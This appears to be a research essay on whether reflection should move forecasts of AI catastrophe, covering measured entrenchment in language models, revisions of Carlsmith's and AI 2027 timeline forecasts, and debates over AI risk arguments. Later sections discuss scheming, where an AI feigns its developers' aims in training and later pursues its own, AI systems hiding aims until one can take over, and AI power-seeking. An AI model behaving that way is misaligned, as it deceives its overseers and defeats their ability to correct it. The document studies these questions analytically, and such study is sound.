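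The slope may not reflect the reasoning model's own beliefs, either. He and colleagues didn't ask the models for probabilities, because models' reports of their own confidence are often unreliable. Instead, another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability before the first step and after each one. It was told to answer according to its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". Strictly speaking, the slope describes how the reasoning changes a reader's probability. The judge also received all the steps at once, so its supposedly initial probability may already reflect later arguments. Other judge models gave similar ratings, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78. Two human raters also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, but they covered only about twenty problems each.

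Random errors in the judge's ratings probably don't explain the positive slopes. If the judge rates an early belief too high, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope down. The real slopes may therefore be somewhat larger than the measured ones.

### Drift that a slope cannot detect

The slope also doesn't capture the constant in the fitted line, but the martingale property requires both to be zero. If a model raised every probability by 10 points whenever it thought longer, its Martingale Score would be zero even though the change would be predictable. The movement test can miss the same drift. The table compares three measures for a reasoner starting with credences of 20%, 50% and 80% on three questions.

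| Credences after thinking | Average change | Slope | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, 50%, 86% | 0 | 0.2 | −0.024 |
| 26%, 50%, 74% | 0 | −0.2 | 0.024 |
| 30%, 60%, 90% | 10 points | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the reasoner becomes more certain of its opinions, and in the second less certain. These patterns don't change the average, but the slope and the movement test both detect them. In the last row every credence rises by the same amount, which only the average shows.

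The average also has a weakness, because it depends on the wording of the questions. If half ask whether a catastrophe will happen and half ask whether the world will avoid one, growing pessimism raises some probabilities and lowers others, and the average change may be zero. To find out whether thinking makes a model more pessimistic about AI, a researcher has to word the questions so that a higher probability means the same thing in all of them.

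Language models also allow a more direct test than any of these. A researcher could ask a model for a quick probability, then have it reason at length a hundred times from the same starting point and average the answers. If the quick answer is 5% and the long ones average 15%, thinking longer raises this model's probability on this question. The researcher doesn't need to know the true answer or combine the question with others. Nobody can run this test on a person, because a person can't forget a month of thought and start again. The test wouldn't show whether 15% was more accurate than 5%, since all hundred runs can share the same mistake.

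He and colleagues also tested models that are now old. Newer AI systems have settled conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Five of the six models dated from before companies routinely trained models to reason at length, or weren't trained that way. The exception, DeepSeek R1, was clearly the least entrenched, with an average slope of about 0.05 on ChangeMyView, compared with about 0.11 for the other five. One model isn't enough to show that the training made the difference, and He and colleagues say that they haven't studied such models systematically. Companies also do much of that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Even R1 was about twice as entrenched on ChangeMyView as in forecasting, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe has something in common with both kinds of question.

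## Which published AI forecasts have moved without new evidence?

The best record of how thinking changes human forecasters' probabilities is the forecasts they have published and later revised. Forecasters may revise a number because something happened in the world, they found a mistake, they are now answering a different question, or they thought further about facts they already had. Like further thought, correcting a mistake needs no new evidence about AI, since the forecaster could have found it on the day of publication. A revision often has several of these causes, and forecasters rarely say how much each contributed.

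### Carlsmith's 5%

Joe Carlsmith reached his 5% in a 2021 report by multiplying six probabilities. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be practical to build AI systems with advanced planning abilities. If so, he gave an 80% chance that people would have strong reasons to build them, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look useful. He then gave a 65% chance that some unsafe systems would do serious damage by seeking power, a 40% chance that this would grow until humans lost control for good, and a 95% chance that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

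Soon after publishing his report, Carlsmith decided that its 5% estimate was too low, because he expected to be more frightened of the AI systems it described than 5% implied. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, says that his estimate was above 10% a year after the report came out.

Carlsmith's estimate is the product of six probabilities, so small changes to several of them can double it. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four middle figures raises the total from 5% to just over 10%, and it is hard to think of an event that would require or rule out any one of those changes.

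By his own account, Carlsmith changed his mind mainly by thinking, though he isn't certain of this. He wrote in 2023 that he might have received enough worrying evidence in the meantime to justify the change, or might have been wrong in 2021. The doubling doesn't prove a mistake, since a consistent forecaster can assign up to a 50% chance to their estimate doubling. Further thought was probably the main cause, but a year of AI news and a set of critical reviews also came between his two estimates.

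Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects those reviews, along with some of his replies. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecasting project, multiplied his own six numbers and then said that his real estimate was more pessimistic than the result. He blamed the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which people who split a claim into many steps tend to leave some doubt at every step and forget that the later steps may be more likely if the early ones have come true. Carlsmith has also credited Kokotajlo with pointing out that a person's gut reaction to a machine can differ from what their forecast implied.

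Kokotajlo and Carlsmith also argued about timelines. Kokotajlo thought that someone who is 80% sure that a trillion times more computing power would be enough for such systems should be at least 40% sure that a million times more would be. Carlsmith first rejected this, having read it "wrongly, and too quickly", and then accepted something close to it. But he was only 65% sure that a trillion times more would be enough, so he could stay at 25% for a million times more. Further thought changed which combinations of probabilities he considered reasonable without changing his forecast.

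Another reviewer's six numbers multiplied to 0.4%. The reviewer had expected a couple of percent, was a little surprised, and suspected that splitting the question into so many steps had lowered the result. The gap can't be due to news, because the same person gave both figures at about the same time. We can't tell from the gap which figure was better, since the six-step method may have lowered the answer artificially or the reviewer's intuition may have been too high.

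A commenter on the reviews gave a reason to suspect the method. If you are too humble to go above 99% on any step, ten practically certain steps will multiply to only about 90%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later gave the same survey to 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It asked them whether their multiplied figure differed from the one they would have given directly. A forecaster can make this comparison in a few minutes, and a large difference suggests that more thought could move whichever number they publish.

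### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They also published a model of when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended a trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found this trend.

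In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model. In their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo reject most of it but admit several mistakes. One was a bug in how the model calculated how much AI systems help AI research before they become superhuman coders. Fixing it made the median arrival date nine months later. After they had addressed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small fixes of their own, the median had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

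Almost none of the 27-month change came from anything that had happened in AI. Nine months of it came from correcting a bug that nobody defends. The other eighteen are harder to classify, because they include improvements as well as corrections of outright mistakes.

Lifland had partly expected this. The model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, depending on the version, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be confused or leave something out. He couldn't have named the specific bug, but he suspected that the mistakes he hadn't found made the model's date too early, so he moved his forecast before anyone found them. This is a published example of someone acting on an anticipated update, and the corrections did move the date later, as he had expected.

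The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031 if every uncertain input takes its median value. The April version gave January 2027 on its closest comparable setting. The project breaks the five-year difference down by cause, and most of the causes can be sorted, at least roughly, by whether they involved new evidence.

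| What changed in the model | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of various inputs | about 1 year | New evidence for 0.6 years, unclear for the rest |
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | about 2 years | Corrected errors and further thought |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year | Unclear |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | about 1 year | Further thought |

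The two-year item includes an assumption that the modellers hadn't noticed. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, which would be true only if improvements never became harder to find. Seeing this problem didn't require an experiment, because economists have long studied diminishing returns to research. The same item includes the bug that titotal found, so the five years overlap with the earlier 27 months and shouldn't be added to them.

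Of the five years, 0.6 clearly came from new measurements, which showed AI improving more slowly on long tasks than the old model had predicted. If all the "unclear" changes also came from new evidence, the total would be two years, so new evidence explains between about an eighth and two-fifths of the change. The AI Futures Project also says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

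Thinking can greatly change the forecast from a model like this because some of its inputs are judgments that no current data can settle. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a model with 8 inputs instead of 33, gives as its main example a number for whether each doubling in task length gets easier or harder than the last. Changing that number alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo prefers to assume that the doublings get easier, partly because an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have no limit on the length it could handle. Assuming steady doublings instead would delay the date in his version of the model by five years, to 2034.

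### Why did they change their minds?

A forecaster's own estimate can move by a different amount from their model's, and for different reasons. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given since 2018 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The project now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, both smaller shifts than the model's.

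The list gives reasons for many of the changes, but some are vague. Lifland's median fell from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. He writes that he has forgotten exactly why, and guesses that AI had progressed faster than he expected. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, and he remembers only that he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned good arguments from them, treated their opinions as evidence or simply picked up their views, and nobody can now tell which. In July 2025 he moved his median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He didn't say how much of the two-year change came from each.

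Even a reason written down at the time can be uncertain. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He said he was convinced by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing, which would make this a case of reflection. But he added that he was probably convinced because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown", in which companies had been gaining less from training ever-larger models on more text. If he is right, he found the argument persuasive only because of news he had already absorbed.

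Outsiders have less information about why a forecast changed. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, TheZvi attributed Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 to events since the scenario's publication, but Kokotajlo had announced the move two months before the scenario came out in April.

Some apparent revisions compare answers to different questions. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had compared the single year he had once thought most likely, 2027, with his new median. His old median was already 2028, so the comparison overstated the change by a year. A much larger drop in his record, from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November, also compares different quantities. The project inferred the 2050 figure from a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the 2030 figure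 was his median for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

Whether a forecast changed because of new evidence or a corrected error can depend on who describes the change. Tom Davidson's influential model gave a median of about 2040 for AI with an economic impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, but updating the model's inputs moves that date to around 2030. The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes this as fixing an error in Davidson's estimates. The AI Futures Project's post on its new model instead attributes the change to new data, because computing power and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson expected. Both descriptions could be true if better estimates were available when Davidson built the model and later events confirmed them.

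### The revisions of 2026

The next change was in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates, and the forecasters attributed it mostly to events. The milestone was now the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Task lengths had kept growing quickly with new models, and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task lengths from 5.5 months to 4.

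One of their reasons was "further analysis" of data they already had, and another was a change of judgment. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a human three years. After seeing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, he lowered this to one year. If task lengths double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. He was responding to evidence, because a new model prompted the change, but the model's test results don't establish that one year is the right requirement, and someone else could have seen the same model and kept the requirement at three years.

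Kokotajlo had predicted the direction of this revision. On 30 December 2025 he wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he returned to the question in one to three months. Yet he left his median unchanged. Since he expected the update, it seems he should have made it at once.

Kokotajlo may not have been inconsistent, because the martingale property applies to probabilities and not to median dates. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a milestone comes in 2028 and a 40% chance that it comes in 2040, and you will soon find out which. Your median is 2028. After the news it will be either 2028 or 2040, and the average of those, weighted by their chances, is almost 2033. You can therefore expect your median to move later by nearly five years on average, while expecting no average change in the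 probability of any date. To show that Kokotajlo was inconsistent, we would need to know that he expected his probability of, say, an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 to rise. His wording suggests that he did, but he didn't give a number. The April revision also doesn't specify how much the private information contributed.

The purest example of reflection in the timelines record is a forecaster's reply to the April post. The forecaster gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but later corrected this to say they were closer to Lifland's. They said they had moved to slightly later dates mostly by "thinking more carefully about what my views should be", and that their views weren't very stable on reflection. They cited no news or bug as a reason, but the change was small, and another person might have moved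 the other way.

In August 2026 the project changed its methods again, but this time its dates hardly moved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, which is how much faster AI makes their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup, and that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028, close to his April forecast.

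Up to six months of that figure comes from Kokotajlo deferring to other people's opinions. Surveys of employees at Anthropic suggested to him that the excess doubles about every 3.5 months, which would give an answer of about 15 months. He used a doubling time of five months instead, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgment he respects, thought the doubling was slower.

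All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the inputs depended less on judgment. Kokotajlo and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had already seen the results of a simplified version. They accept that they may have unconsciously confirmed what they already believed, which can keep a forecast from changing even if it is wrong.

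They also clarified the question in August. Their forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Their earlier documents implied that they had allowed for such delays, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. The small move to earlier dates may therefore partly reflect the changed question, though nobody can say how much. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo from the summer of 2026, give his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. This is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, which he dates to spring 2028, so the later date doesn't show a delay in his forecast.

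As of late November 2026, the August update was the latest timelines forecast on the AI Futures Project's blog. In the eighteen months before that update, corrections and new modelling moved the project's dates later by years, and then events moved them one or two years earlier. Lifland still sets his own date for the Automated Coder later than the model's, to allow for mistakes he hasn't found. He adjusts it by less than he did in 2025 because he and others have now tested the model more thoroughly.

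### Sceptics and worriers

These records come from a few people who publish their numbers because they care about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied larger groups. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent several months on questions about threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, with prizes for both accuracy and persuading others. At the end, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

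In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven were specialists worried about AI. Over eight weeks, each spent between 25 and 100 hours reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers by 2030 might change their minds. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

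The worried group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. Nearly all of the movement in percentage points was on the worried side, because that group's median started 250 times as high as the sceptics'. It was still about 167 times as high at the end.

The institute found little sign that the disagreement came from a failure to engage or from misunderstanding, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups disagreed more about the longer run than about the next few years, with the sceptics expecting powerful AI to arrive later and society to have more time to respond. One of the best short-term questions identified, whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030, was expected to close only about one point of the twenty-point gap. The groups also disagreed about the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence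 before they would accept that something unprecedented was likely, while the worried group thought that creating machines more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

Changing the question narrowed the gap between the groups' forecasts far more than the debate did. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

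The participants may have moved little because they had already thought the arguments through. The specialists had worked on AI risk for years, and people who have already weighed the arguments shouldn't expect their forecasts to change, on average, after hearing them again. People who start from different assumptions can think carefully for a long time and still disagree widely. Alternatively, the participants may have been entrenched and would have resisted any argument from the other side.

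The high median fell and the low one rose, so if the participants were entrenched, it wasn't in the way that He and colleagues measured in language models with the Martingale Score. The participants may instead have moved in the right direction but too little. The medians aren't enough to tell, partly because they hide individual changes. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest number, so the other ten people could all have changed their minds without moving it, as long as none of them crossed it.

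The sceptics' estimate was so low, though, that it is hard to believe they were completely open-minded. If a sceptic thought there was even a 1% chance that 20% was the right credence, that alone would add 0.2 percentage points to their estimate, more than the whole 0.12%. An estimate of 0.12% allows at most a 0.6% chance. Someone in the worried group, by contrast, could give the sceptics an even chance of being right and arrive at 20% by putting catastrophe at 40% otherwise. The sceptics may still have been right, since some claims deserve a very low probability, but they had to be more than 99% sure that the specialists they had just spent eight weeks with were overestimating the danger.

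On both readings, part of the small movement may have come from learning other people's opinions rather than from reflection. If each side gave the other's opinion a little weight, the medians would move towards each other as they did, even if nobody found any of the arguments convincing. To measure reflection alone, an experimenter would have to give people arguments they hadn't met before, without saying who believed them or what probability anyone else gave.

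## Does the unfinished state of AI risk arguments justify an anticipated update?

The sceptics and specialists in those debates disagreed about a case for AI catastrophe that is still unfinished. Critics have found gaps in its main arguments, and defenders have tried to fill them. Anyone who expects one side to win seems to know which way their own p(doom) will move.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a simpler version of this problem in safety reports about particle colliders. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientists who wrote it may have made a mistake, so their figure is only the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

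P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. This calculation averages over whether the argument is sound, in the same way that the martingale property comes from averaging over possible evidence.

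### A 40% chance of surviving

Suppose a forecaster gives an argument for AI catastrophe by 2060 a 40% chance of surviving careful scrutiny. They would put the catastrophe at 30% if it survives and 5% if it doesn't. Their p(doom) today should be:

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 15% and believes that more thinking has a 60% chance of lowering that estimate by 10 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 15. The estimate is more likely to fall than rise, but the average change is zero, so the forecaster should stay at 15%.

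Someone who gives the same three figures should put the probability at 15% today. If they say 30% because nobody has refuted the argument yet, or 5% until the work is finished, they are treating the argument's survival or its failure as certain.

The 5% is there because catastrophe could still happen even if this argument for it fails. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, makes a similar point in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He compares the early arguments about AI risk to a published proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. A reader who notices these problems shouldn't conclude that the theorem is false, because somebody may be able to repair the proof.

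Fixing a flaw in an argument can even strengthen its conclusion. One safety analysis for an American collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. It relied partly on natural collisions in space not having destroyed the Earth. But nobody would be around to notice if they had, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected analysis put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

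Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. For an argument about AI, the theory might be that advanced systems will pursue goals, and the model might describe which goals training gives them. A forecaster who gives the theory a 60% chance of being right, the model 70% if the theory is right, and the calculations 95% would multiply these to get about a 40% chance that the argument is sound.

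Reviewers can also misjudge an argument. Suppose the argument has a 40% chance of being sound, and reviewers catch 80% of flawed arguments but wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. If the argument passes, its chance of being sound rises to 75%, and p(doom) rises to about 24%. If the reviewers reject it, p(doom) falls to about 7%. Expected p(doom) is still 15%, but both changes are smaller than with perfect reviewers.

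### Doubting a very low number

When an argument gives a moderate probability and is very unlikely to be flawed, allowing for error barely changes the probability, as in Ord and colleagues' example of a change from 10% to 10.001%. Allowing for error matters much more for arguments about AI, which may well be flawed, and for any argument that gives an extreme probability.

The philosopher David Thorstad has put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in five million, an estimate that Carlsmith has discussed. Thorstad later called even this too generous, and he doubts that estimating the risk is good methodology. Suppose the main argument, if sound, would justify a probability of 30%. Then someone at one in five million must give the argument less than a one-in-1.5-million chance of being sound. It is hard to be that sure of any set of philosophical objections. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical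 estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals.

The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe because of one argument should ask what probability they would give if that argument failed. If they think the argument has a 5% chance of failing, and would then put catastrophe at 50%, their credence should be about 97.4%.

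### Each side predicts the other's change

Sceptics may expect the case for catastrophe to weaken as people examine it, while others expect people to fill its gaps. Each side can, without contradicting itself, predict that the other will change its mind.

Suppose both sides agree that the right probability of catastrophe is 30% if the argument survives scrutiny and 5% if it doesn't. A sceptic gives the argument a 10% chance of surviving, so their probability of catastrophe is 7.5%. A worried researcher gives it an 80% chance, so theirs is 25%. The sceptic expects the researcher's probability to fall by 17.5 percentage points on average, and the researcher expects the sceptic's to rise by the same amount. Neither expects their own to change on average.

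A sceptic who expects the field to become less worried has no further reason to lower their own probability of catastrophe, because it already reflects their doubts about the argument for AI risk. But a worried researcher who privately agrees that the argument will probably weaken, and still gives the probability it would justify if it held up, should lower that probability now.

### The sudden jump

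The early history of AI risk arguments seems to favour the sceptics. Bostrom made the most detailed early case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Adamczewski argues that Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is likely depends on a sudden jump in the abilities of one AI system. With gradual progress, it would be harder for one system to get far enough ahead of the others to take control. People could also learn from the failures of weaker systems, including failed attempts at deception.

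By 2019, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace were arguing that AI could be dangerous without such a jump. If companies throughout the economy deployed systems with the wrong aims, human values might gradually lose influence over the future. Other writers worried about misuse or war. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided whether the harm they described would count as existential.

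Garfinkel had found Bostrom's book convincing when he first read it. By 2020 his credence in an existential accident had fallen to roughly a tenth of what it had been, though he wasn't sure how to quantify the change. A fall that large doesn't prove his earlier credence was a mistake, because Ville's bound restricts falls much less than rises unless the forecaster starts out nearly sure of catastrophe. Garfinkel was more sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, but many existed only as a few blog posts. The economist Robin Hanson had objected to one of Christiano's, saying economics gives no reason to think people are worse off hiring smarter agents. Christiano replied, and the discussion petered out. Much of Garfinkel's remaining concern came from the simpler thought that AI systems already have safety problems, and the danger may grow as they become more powerful.

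Defenders have also tried to replace the missing premise. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* responds to the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks that a more recent version of the case still assumes a sharp threshold. It argues that abilities could grow gradually while behaviour changes suddenly. Several generations of AI systems might hide their aims until one is capable enough to take over and does so. This argument doesn't require a jump in ability, but it does require the earlier systems to hide successfully. Garfinkel thinks that if progress is gradual, people would probably catch some of them first.

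People who kept the conclusion while changing the premises might have been looking for reasons to believe it. But having several arguments for a conclusion can also make it more secure. If three arguments each have an independent 40% chance of surviving, there is a 78% chance that at least one survives. Now suppose all three depend on a shared premise that has a 50% chance of being true, and that each has an independent 80% chance of surviving if it is. Each argument still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one survives falls to just under 50%. A reader therefore needs to know what the old and new arguments have in common, as well as how many there are.

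### Would AI systems seek power?

Most versions of the case for AI catastrophe share the idea that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, which is called *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates this from the stronger claims that AI systems would actually pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish the strongest claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs.

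Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it wouldn't infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the idea that an AI would misunderstand such an instruction, but weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system can know what people want and still act differently.

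According to Thorstad, researchers began looking for mathematical proofs partly because the informal arguments hadn't persuaded people. One of these researchers, Alexander Turner, had suggested his results showed that agents tend to seek control over the future. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he withdrew this claim because both sides of one of his equations depended on the same quantity. But he thought there was a "pretty good chance" that the general theorem he wanted existed.

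The mathematics did improve. In 2021 Turner and colleagues published a theorem suggesting that, for most goals in their model, it helps to keep options open. Turner later extended such results to agents that don't choose perfectly. Thorstad still argues that the 2021 theorem doesn't establish the catastrophic kind of power-seeking, and Turner himself came to think that AI alignment research rests partly on confused ideas. So someone who correctly expected better theorems could still have been wrong to expect them to settle whether AI is dangerous.

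Other philosophers have reached mixed conclusions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may not help much with prediction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals, and say that the exact force of these arguments "remains under investigation".

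### Counting the possible schemers

A second dispute concerns *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. In a report on the subject, Carlsmith argued that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific ones. By this *counting argument*, scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it.

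Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers for most of the roughly 100 million other pairs of numbers. By the same kind of counting, the network should fail on new problems, but in practice such networks learn to add. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their examples perfectly and do no better than chance on new ones, so bad solutions exist, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is "perhaps 0.1% or less".

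Carlsmith's response imagines that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, Chinese is a sensible guess. You then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. You would have guessed wrong about his leisure by counting venues, but that is little evidence about what he eats. To extend the lesson from addition to scheming, we need to know why training finds solutions that work on new problems, and whether the same tendency favours honest systems. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence of such a tendency would quickly outweigh any counting argument. He also said that if all the arguments for scheming failed, that would be an important update to his p(doom).

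Another critic, Steven Byrnes, argued that a schemer would give the right answers during training whatever its goal was, so good performance doesn't show that a model has the intended goal. One reader, who had given the essay a "very grudging +9" for its main point, lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes.

The dispute continued in 2026. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares "a random goal" to a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on its edge. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, we can't say which goals are likely without knowing something about how training chooses them. One commenter objected that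 friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing. The reply was that very few possible DNA sequences produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Still, the post gives counting arguments some weight, unlike Belrose and Pope.

The formula applies to this criticism too. Suppose the chance of scheming is 0.1% if Belrose and Pope are right and 20% if they are wrong. Someone who is 90% sure that Belrose and Pope are right should put the chance of scheming at about 2%. To stay near 0.1%, that person would need to be well over 99% sure.

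### Is there a trend to extrapolate?

In these histories, the case for AI risk weakened more often than it strengthened. Many researchers stopped accepting an important premise of Bostrom's argument, Garfinkel became much less worried, and the power-seeking and counting arguments now look less decisive than they once did. But Turner's theorems improved, the objection to counting arguments weakened somewhat, and Carlsmith more than doubled his own estimate.

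That isn't enough to establish a trend. If we had five independent cases, each equally likely to go either way, at least four would go in the same direction three times out of eight. These cases aren't independent, because Garfinkel and Adamczewski both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were examining the same book. They are also the cases people wrote about. A critic who finds a flaw has something to publish, while a reader who finds none usually doesn't.

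A flawed premise in one argument can also leave the conclusion almost as likely as before, if other arguments support it. Carlsmith's estimate rose in the same years that philosophers were finding more gaps in the arguments.

A forecaster should count even a reliable trend only once. Suppose a forecaster learned that 60% of similar arguments had failed and therefore gave the new one a 40% chance of surviving. The 15% in the earlier example would already reflect this record. Lowering it again because "these arguments usually fail" would count the failures twice. The record would justify lowering the estimate only if the forecaster had been assuming a higher survival rate.

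### Waiting for a paper in *Nature*

Some sceptics say they will take AI catastrophe seriously when the case for it meets normal academic standards. Carlsmith imagines one who stays below one in a thousand until there is a paper in *Nature* or something equivalent. He replies that if there is even a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would take the sceptic past 1%, their number should already be moving. The possibility of the paper contributes more than:

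0.1 × 1% = 0.1%

That is already 0.1%, before counting any chance of catastrophe if the paper never appears. If the sceptic would put that chance at 0.05%, their overall estimate today should be about 0.15%. Each year without a paper should then lower their estimate a little, since they had thought one might appear.

The sceptic can consistently keep a lower probability if they think such a paper is very unlikely or wouldn't convince them. Perhaps they think, for example, that a journal might publish it because the subject is fashionable. But if the paper wouldn't change their mind, they can't say they are waiting for it.

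Sceptics also need to decide in advance what would count as a finished argument. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini in *Philosophy Compass*, reviews two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), reviews arguments on the other side. A review in a philosophy journal isn't an endorsement. A sceptic could fairly say that neither paper is what they had in mind, but if they never name a standard, they can say that about every paper.

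Waiting makes more sense as a rule for action. Garfinkel was uncomfortable with people spending millions of dollars or changing careers on the strength of a few blog posts, but he thought a lot of resources should go into finding out whether the risk was real. A funder who puts the risk at 15% can reasonably pay to have the argument checked before paying for anything else, and doesn't have to pretend their credence is 5% to justify it.

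### Considerations nobody has thought of

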